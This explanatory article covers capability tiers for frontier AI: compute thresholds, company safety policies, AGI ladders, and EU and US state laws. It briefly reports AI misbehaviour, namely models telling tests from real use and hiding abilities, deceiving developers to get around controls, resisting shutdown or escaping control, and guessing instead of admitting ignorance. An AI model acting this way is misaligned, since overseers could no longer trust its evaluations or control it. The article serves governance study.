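# Capability tiers for frontier AI systems and what distinguishes the highest tier

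## What a capability tier is and what "highest" can mean

A capability tier is a class of AI systems defined by what they can do. Companies, legislators and researchers use tiers to decide which systems need extra testing, tighter security or limits on who may use them. Most of these systems are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft contracts without separate training for each, so it is hard to judge from its intended purpose what harm it could do. Tiers therefore sort systems by ability or by a proxy for it.

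Tiers are defined in advance, rather than as each model arrives, because a developer that has already paid for a model wants to use it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that limits written down beforehand make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk has emerged is acceptable. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) adds that public tiers let outsiders see how much risk society is taking on.

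Tiers also keep heavy duties off most developers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. The chairs who led its drafting assumed that its duties would fall on only about 5 to 15 providers. The Future Society's *Heavy is the head that wears the crown*, an early proposal for European rules, reserved the full set of requirements for a few providers and gave the lightest set to the more than 400 makers of generative AI it counted.

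### Inputs, capability and risk

The easiest way to sort models into tiers is by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can forecast it before training starts. The AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and American rules have used 10^26. But compute is only an indirect indicator of potential harm. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend compute only as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look.

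Training compute has become less useful even as a filter. Early rules counted the compute for pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through rewarded attempts, and the compute a finished model uses for each answer have since grown in relative importance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data and more efficient algorithms can also raise capability without increasing FLOP. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* applies the term "governance misspecification" to this sort of definition, which is lawyers' term for a legal stand-in that drifts away from the purpose of the law.

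A capability threshold is a stated ability that, once a model has it, calls for stronger safeguards, such as filters on use, limits on access, security and monitoring. Developers can test for an ability, but only once they have a model to test. These tests don't measure other factors that affect harm, including how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well prepared their targets are.

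Risk includes those things, since it combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Older industries set limits on risk. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this practice with frontier AI, where developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. They do so because estimates of risk from AI are still too unreliable to settle a decision by themselves, in the judgement of Koessler and colleagues, who advise companies to decide how much risk would be too much, work out which capabilities would create that risk, and then test for those capabilities. Caputo and colleagues would go further where the data allow it and sort the systems themselves into risk tiers, defined by expected harm.

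Sorting models by compute, ability or risk can give very different results. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to build a model called Harrier, much of it on practice in computer security, and in tests Harrier breaks into reasonably well-defended company networks without human help. A law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not cover Harrier, but a scheme that sorts by hacking ability would place it near the top. Nobody can place it by risk without knowing who will use it.

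*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much harm an AI system adds. For each kind of attack, the method is to multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success, then subtract the harm that the same kind of attack would do without AI. Suppose that without Harrier, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success, for a total of $10 million. With Harrier open to the public as an online service, they make 2,000 attempts and succeed 8% of the time, which brings the total to $32 million. Harrier therefore adds $22 million of damage a year.

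An exposure factor then adjusts for the form of release. It equals 1 for a public online service and less for access limited to vetted users. It can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because whoever holds the weights can run the model, retrain it and strip out its protections. With invented factors and an invented limit of $50 million a year, Harrier comes out like this:

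| Form of release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year | Against the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted security teams only | 0.05 | $1.1 million | Below |
| Public online service | 1 | $22 million | Below |
| Published weights | 3 | $66 million | Above |

If thieves copied the weights from the developer's servers, Harrier would move from the top row towards the bottom one, even though its abilities had not changed. The arithmetic is also less exact than it looks. Anterola and colleagues call their parameter values illustrative, and for biological weapons they found the evidence too limited to support any number.

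Actual company rules differ in the same way. In the 2025 versions that Anterola and colleagues compared, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks described what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's referred to additional expected harm, so the same model could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

### Three meanings of "highest"

The "highest tier" can mean the highest level that any current model has reached or the highest level that a capability scheme defines. Suppose a scheme has four levels, the model Harrier is at level 3, and no model is at level 4. Harrier is then in the highest tier in the first sense but not the second. Neither level is necessarily a ceiling, meaning a point that no system should pass whatever its safeguards.

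The European code distinguishes the tiers a company's models have reached from the tiers the company has defined. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. They must also define, for each of the main risks, at least one tier that the model under assessment has not reached. (The code calls these "systemic risk tiers", but requires companies to define them by capabilities and lets them add estimates of risk.) A company whose new model reaches its highest defined tier must therefore define a higher one. The code keeps the top tier empty so that there is a plan for the next model before anyone has built it. The weakness is that a promise about an empty tier is easy to make, and no company has yet had to keep one.

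Risk ceilings are common in other industries. Koessler and colleagues write that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Many industries use a similar pair of limits, and operators must reduce any risk between them as far as is reasonably practicable. Most AI thresholds resemble the lower limit more than the upper one. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". This condition allows a company that believes its safeguards are adequate to cross a threshold and continue.

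### Lines that stay put and lines that move

A tier can be defined by an absolute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, which stays fixed as models grow, or by a relative one, which moves with the best current models. Brundage and colleagues use a relative threshold, counting any general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed fixed and relative thresholds for training compute. They projected the total compute available for AI, growing roughly fourfold a year, assumed how much of it would go into training, and divided that among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They estimate that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26,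 with each year adding more than the year before. A relative threshold that includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year (median forecast; 90% confidence interval 6 to 35).

Compute thresholds can become outdated quickly. In March 2025 *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold above the frontier. A month later Kumar and Manning cited estimates that two publicly available models had already passed it. Similarly, in the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above a fixed speed, and according to LawAI it had to revise the limit six times within a decade.

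Relative lines keep the group small, but a model can leave the tier and remain just as dangerous. In two years Harrier may be far enough behind the frontier to leave the tier, yet it will still be able to break into the same networks if nobody has repaired them. Brundage and colleagues want scrutiny of the newest systems because people understand those least. A moving line suits that aim much better than it suits preventing a specific harm. The AI Act uses both a relative line and a fixed one. It ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and then presumes that any model above 10^25 FLOP qualifies. The chairs of the European Commission's drafting group warned that the fixed number would soon cover more than the most advanced models, and urged the Commission to update it or explore criteria based on capability.

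### From a threat to a safeguard

Laboratories that handle germs have long worked with tiers. The United States has four biosafety levels, with stricter containment at each level (*AI Governance & Regulatory Compliance Resource*). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, based its AI Safety Levels on them. The analogy is loose because a laboratory can usually look up what a known germ does before ordering a sample, while the developer of a new AI model has no such record and has to find out by testing.

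Developers define capability tiers in fairly similar ways. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. Companies write these policies themselves, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new legislation increasingly builds them into reporting requirements.

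A company starts by identifying a threat, meaning a plausible way a model could lead to a catastrophe. The most common threats in METR's comparison are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. The company then uses the threat to derive a threshold, the ability a model would need to make that threat a real possibility.

For weapons, the threshold usually concerns uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with the tools they would otherwise use. The measured uplift therefore depends on the baseline. OpenAI's policy compares a model's help with biological weapons to that of the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's uses a hypothetical world without generative AI as its baseline. Other developers, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, compare a new model with their own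 previous one or with a competitor's. These comparisons can hide large cumulative gains. If the threshold is a gain of five percentage points and each of five successive models adds two points over the one before, no model crosses the threshold even though the total gain is ten points.

The next step is testing, where the difficulty is elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, has observed that models that fail when given a bare question and no tools often succeed with a better set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration." A failed test therefore gives only a lower bound on ability. A passed test can also be uninformative if the test is saturated, meaning that models score so near its maximum that it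 no longer separates them. A saturated test cannot show how far beyond the threshold a model has gone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold is therefore a judgement, usually made by the company itself. The European code requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, among other things. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added these safeguards even though nobody had shown that the models had crossed the threshold.

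The two main kinds of safeguard are controls on use, such as filters and access restrictions, and protections against theft of the model's weights. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include the first kind, and eleven include the second. For cases where safeguards fall short, nine policies set conditions for holding back a release and eight set conditions for halting development. The European code requires a company that finds a risk unacceptable to add protections and then repeat the whole assessment.

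The timing of these duties is awkward because many take effect at release, but companies also practise internal deployment, using a model inside the company before releasing it to the public or without ever doing so. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if it never appears in an outside product. The code makes some allowance for this, with lighter tests throughout a model's life, but it ties the deadline for the full assessment to the date the model goes on the market.

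## Ladders that compare AI with human ability

Company thresholds usually concern one threat at a time, such as help with a biological weapon. Other schemes grade a whole system by comparing it with people. Most of these try to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. According to research reviewed by LawAI, policymakers tend to define AI by human-like performance, while AI researchers more often define it by technical function.

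### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter. It concludes that a series of levels, like those the car industry uses for self-driving, would be more useful than a single threshold.

Their scheme has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard, and it has only two values. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Together they make a grid, which the authors filled with examples from 2023:

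| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
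| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better or worse on the rest. *Levels of AGI* rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which put them at level 1 overall. The "Virtuoso" level has since been renamed "Exceptional", but the percentiles are unchanged.

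A general system at level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence, able to do a wide range of tasks better than any human. Morris and colleagues add that it might do things people cannot do at all, such as communicate with animals by analysing their sounds and movements.

Autonomy has a separate scale, which describes how people and an AI system divide the work. At level 0 a person does everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool for small sub-tasks, like a grammar checker, and at level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work, but only when someone asks. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At level 4 it leads with guidance from a person, and at level 5 it is an agent that acts without continuous oversight. Greater ability makes the higher levels workable, but designers can still choose a lower one, so a company could sell a superhuman system purely as a tool.

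"Levels of AGI" does not include a test to go with its grid. It leaves open which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning new skills, are compulsory. It says the share is likely to be very high but below 100%, since people aren't good at everything either. Ruling a level out is easier, because a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

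### Stages, scores and tiers

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had its own five-level scale. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. According to Quartz, a reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools, and an agent can act for a user for several days. An innovator helps with invention, and the top level is AI that can do the work of an organization. OpenAI told its staff that it was at level 1 and close to level 2.

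These stages describe roles rather than degrees of skill, and a system does not have to reach them in order. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, helps scientists make discoveries but cannot hold a conversation. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, wondered where AGI sat on the scale, since OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Axios suspected that the company had only replaced one vague term with another, because "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI.

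*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a list of things to test, which both ladders lacked. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on human ability tests. The score covers ten abilities drawn from the theory, each worth 10%, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI.

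GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it. The definition specifies tasks that anyone can check by hand rather than a fixed dataset, and testers can add the best evaluations available at the time.

Unlike the other schemes, *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) attaches legal duties to its levels. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. A system's level depends on how many of three traits it has to a high degree. Strong autonomy means carrying out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions with little human oversight. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks the developer did not train for. Strong intelligence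 means matching human experts at what the system does best and, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three traits | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audit by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved estimate that keeps the risk of major harm below a set limit |
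| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Approval of a safety and security plan | Mathematical proof that the system meets its specification |
| 4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

In early 2025 the institute put AlphaFold in Tier 1, for intelligence alone, and OpenAI's o3 in Tier 2, for intelligence and generality. It treats the triple combination differently because only humans have all three traits so far. A system that had them could replace people and might also escape their control. The proof for Tier 3 must therefore show, among other things, that the system will never resist being turned off. The institute calls today's neural networks unverifiable and hopes that AI will learn to write conventional code that people can verify. Taken literally, the Tier 3 rule would bar any AGI that is itself a large neural network from the market.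 Tier 4 is a compute limit that stays in place until countries agree to lift it.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which shares three co-authors with the company's 2023 paper. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Some resemble those of Hendrycks and colleagues, such as memory and reasoning, but others are new, such as attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Testers would give a system and a large sample of people the same private tasks for each faculty, then calculate the percentage of people the system beats. The result is a profile with ten entries and no overall level. Several faculties still lack good tests, so Google opened a public contest to build them, announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026).

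### Placing a system from late 2026

This example treats OpenAI's strongest systems of late 2026, its research agents and its public model GPT-6.2 Astra, as a single system. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). However, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, instead of admitting that it did not know.

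In mathematical proof, the system arguably belongs at level 5 of Levels of AGI, as a narrow system, since specialists had tried for years to settle the conjecture. Its general level depends on rules that Morris and colleagues left open. The system is probably Competent, and perhaps Expert, if doing well on most cognitive tasks is enough, but its guessing could hold it at Emerging if a system must also know the limits of its own knowledge. Competent seems the fairest reading, and Levels of AGI describes "Competent AGI" as the level that best matches many earlier ideas of AGI.

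On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues the proof adds nothing, because GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics. Only the 43 points that GPT-5 missed can make a difference:

- 10 for long-term memory storage
- 7 for speed
- 6 each for working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing
- 4 for hearing
- 3 for reasoning
- 1 for general knowledge

The system would probably lose some of the retrieval points for its guessing, because they depend partly on not making things up. If it still cannot store new memories, it cannot score above 90% however well it does elsewhere. No official figure exists. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A reasonable guess is between 57% and 90%, and no score in that range would meet the definition of AGI.

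The two ladders disagree because Levels of AGI allows a system to fail a minority of tasks, while the 2025 definition allows no failures. Neither gives extra credit for brilliance in one field. The missing memory might not affect the system's place on the Future of Life Institute's tiers. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the flow of fluids. A mathematician disputes where the method came from. If that work counts as strong autonomy, the system is in Tier 3 and OpenAI would need a mathematical proof before deploying it.

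### Which humans

Suppose that Harrier, the invented model that can break into company networks, does this better than 60% of professional security testers. Levels of AGI would rate it Competent at the task. Burnell and colleagues would instead compare it with a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Hardly anyone in that sample could break into a network, so Harrier would beat nearly all of them. The tests of Hendrycks and colleagues do not cover hacking.

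Morris and colleagues compare AI systems with people who have the relevant skill, because outperforming people in a language they do not speak means little. Their lowest level is the exception. It refers to unskilled people, so the step to the next level is small for a common skill and very large for a rare one. Burnell and colleagues want a broad sample of people who have the knowledge usually gained through schooling. Hendrycks and colleagues chose abilities that well-educated people often have, and deliberately excluded the combined expertise of all such people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with a precise comparison group, but notes that they do not state whether it is enough for a system to perform well only when prompted.

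The human comparison group can change even within one profile. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares two results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with human averages. In a mathematics competition, the model scored 13.2 points, 1.99 standard deviations above the human average of 6.24 (standard deviation 3.5). On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41%, about one standard deviation below the human average of 64.2%. But the paper treats the people behind the mathematics average as experts, so the gap between the model's two results would presumably be much wider if both were compared with ordinary adults. The paper presents the numbers only as an illustration, and recommends comparing with average adults for some purposes and with experts where safety or jobs are at stake.

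Comparing AI with people also raises the question of what help each may have. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* describes a dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a test that penalizes a system for taking more steps than a person. If a person needs 10 steps and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%, the square of one tenth. One critic said the organizers had designed the scoring to produce low results. François Chollet, who founded ARC, replied that models do well only when people build elaborate prompts and software around them, and that this scaffolding reflects the intelligence of the people who built it, not the model's.

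Burnell and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and because people use the whole. They admit this is a bit like deciding a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, and they would at least give the human sample the same tools. Their approach seems better for safety decisions, since a criminal will use the tools too.

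A ladder based on human ability puts two systems that both beat every human at the same level, even if one is far ahead of the other. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore uses the Legg-Hutter score, which is a system's expected performance across all tasks that a computer could in principle carry out, or across some other very broad set of tasks. This score doesn't depend on human performance and has no top level. But it is hypothetical, and nobody can test a system on every such task.

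### Systems that are brilliant and poor at once

A person who is very good at one kind of mental work is usually at least passable at related kinds. AI systems' abilities are much less even, so researchers call them "jagged". *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) traces this to missing abilities such as metacognition, flexibility and the ability to update knowledge. A competent adult often notices a weakness and works around it, like a student who studies harder after a bad grade. A system without metacognition may not notice, so its performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on the next.

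*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five levels of generality instead of two. At the fourth, an agent can operate in most domains of human thinking. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this proposal as a criticism of *Levels of AGI* for treating generality as all or nothing. The extra levels help classify a system that covers only a few domains, such as software and science, but not one that covers every domain and performs terribly in a tenth of them.

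Burnell and colleagues avoid the difficulty by giving no overall grade. They argue that a system below the human median on any one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample. Separate scores on ten faculties are more informative than a single level, but a regulator who needs a yes-or-no answer still has to choose a cut-off.

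Morris and several colleagues address the problem in their 2026 paper on jaggedness, where they describe a level as a floor of general ability with spikes rising above it. A system can therefore be human-level without being human-like. They concede that a system with the right spikes could transform parts of society long before its floor reached AGI. Still, they think a low floor limits the effects, because even excellent mathematical ability is of little use without some memory and planning.

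The reply is sensible, but it doesn't quite fit the original 2023 rule, which required a system to reach a level on *most* tasks and so allowed very poor results on the others. A strict floor would rate a system by its worst result. If OpenAI's system still has no lasting memory, a strict floor would put it at the bottom of the ladder, next to the chatbots of 2023.

### Ability and danger

Morris and colleagues attached risks to their levels. Below Expert AGI, they expected harm to come mostly from people, through misuse or accident. They expected job losses at Expert, and the most extreme dangers, such as an AI that deceives its operators, at Exceptional and above. That order holds only if abilities rise roughly together. Harrier could be Emerging at most tasks and still break into networks. Morris and colleagues recognized this problem and warned that a system that learned chemical engineering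 before ethical reasoning might be dangerous.

Percentiles also don't measure uplift, which is what matters for judging misuse. Harrier's rank among professional testers does not show how much it would help a criminal. Hendrycks and colleagues do not try to measure specialist know-how, so a system that scores 57% on their scale might know how to make a weapon when one that scores 100% does not.

Ability also does not show what a system tends to do. Burnell and colleagues say their profile leaves out willingness to take risks and agreement with human values, among other things, and that decisions about deployment need separate tests for these.

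The Future of Life Institute's tiers track danger more closely because they include autonomy, but they depend on how many traits a system is strong in rather than on the harm it could do. A program that designed dangerous viruses better than any biologist, but did nothing else and acted only on request, would be strong in intelligence alone, so it would fall in Tier 1 with AlphaFold. Its developer could train it without telling anyone, and the first official check would be an audit before deployment.

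The 2026 jaggedness paper defends the general level as an early warning. A serious attack usually takes planning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so a rise in the general level makes dangerous spikes in particular abilities more likely and more usable. A very uneven system may also be less likely to escape control, because it needs people to fill its gaps. The paper calls for research to test these links and proposes tracking the general level alongside the specific dangers that company safety frameworks already look for. The 2023 paper had made a similar suggestion, to add test items matched to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels.

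## Legal lines drawn by training compute

Scales that compare AI systems with human ability work only on finished systems, and they differ in what they test. Legislators who wanted to regulate only the most capable models mostly used training compute instead. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26.

### The European class

The AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing budgets long before training starts, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of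 the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) expect providers to estimate training compute before the main training run. Notification can therefore be due before the model is finished.

The provider can dispute the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, using evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the class, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

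Under the guidelines, providers cannot argue that a model poses no systemic risk because they have added safeguards, though those safeguards can count towards meeting the duties that follow. The class is therefore much closer to a capability tier than to a risk tier, despite its name.

The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a panel of independent scientists alerts it. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. In *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, the law firm Paul, Weiss lists the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute and the kinds of input and output among the criteria. The European Commission says autonomy and tool use can also be decisive. A provider can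 ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Harrier is below the compute threshold, but the Commission could argue for designating it because it can use hacking tools on its own. Its provider could reply that one outstanding skill does not make a model equivalent to the most advanced ones, and the Act doesn't settle who would be right.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four extra duties for providers of models in this class. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary paperwork unless they are in this class.

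The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand access to a model, fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers in the systemic-risk class received additional questions.

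The Digital Omnibus on AI amended other parts of the Act in 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Those rules depend on a system's purpose, such as screening job applicants, not on its training compute. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, dated 27 July 2026, still has the threshold of 10^25.

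### Three American states

California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data for general use with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with many more duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

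Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, covering such things as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident. One, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

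A large frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, an attack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The framework must explain how the company defines its capability thresholds, but the law does not set them. Large frontier developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, by default every three months.

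New York's RAISE Act has used the same compute threshold and revenue test since it was amended in March 2026, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires critical incidents to be reported within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026. It also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law has the same two tests, and many of its duties come from the other two laws, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that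 the law sets requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest and requires large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously.

The auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act's requirements for its framework. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more freedom, including to choose their own tests and criteria instead of validating the company's. Under the Illinois rule, a company that follows an undemanding framework may well pass.

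California's law has no equivalent of the European rebuttal or designation. A model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model even if it performs badly, and Harrier is not one, no matter how good it is at hacking. The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

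### Working out the number

For large language models of the common "transformer" design, the Commission's guidelines give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and D is the number of tokens, which are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those P is the number of active parameters.

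Take a second invented model, Osprey, with 4 × 10^11 active parameters (400 billion) and 3 × 10^13 training tokens (30 trillion):

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Osprey is more than seven times over the European line but 28% below the American one.

The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. An Nvidia H100 chip has a top speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. If Osprey's developer used 20,000 of them at half their top speed, pre-training would take about 84 days. Anyone who sees the developer's records of chips and running time can therefore check the total from the formula, which should be roughly the same.

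If the developer spends another 4 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.12 × 10^26. SB 53 expressly counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so Osprey becomes a frontier model in California. Its developer must then publish a full framework if the developer's revenue is above $500 million. The extra compute also counts in Europe, but Osprey was already in the class there.

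The European guidelines give more detail about what counts. If a developer has a model write 100 practice examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the examples are publicly available. Compute for testing, or for experiments that only teach the researchers something, does not count. The developer's estimate must be accurate to within 30%. That margin does not change Osprey's position in Europe, but applied to the total of 1.12 × 10^26, it would give a range from about 7.8 × 10^25 to 1.46 × 10^26, which includes the American line. California's definition mentions neither a margin of error nor the compute for writing practice examples, so two people counting honestly could disagree about whether Osprey is a frontier model.

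### The case for compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose recommendations helped shape SB 53, lists three advantages of training compute as a legal threshold. There are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, developers can estimate it before a model exists, and data centre operators may be able to verify it. Capability tests can be run only once a model exists, and by then a thief could already copy it.

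The first two advantages are greatest for pre-training, which takes months and needs a plan. A developer can decide to do more reinforcement learning late in the process, after seeing how well the last round worked. Under the European guidelines, developers whose first estimate is below the line should therefore keep monitoring their total compute throughout the model's life.

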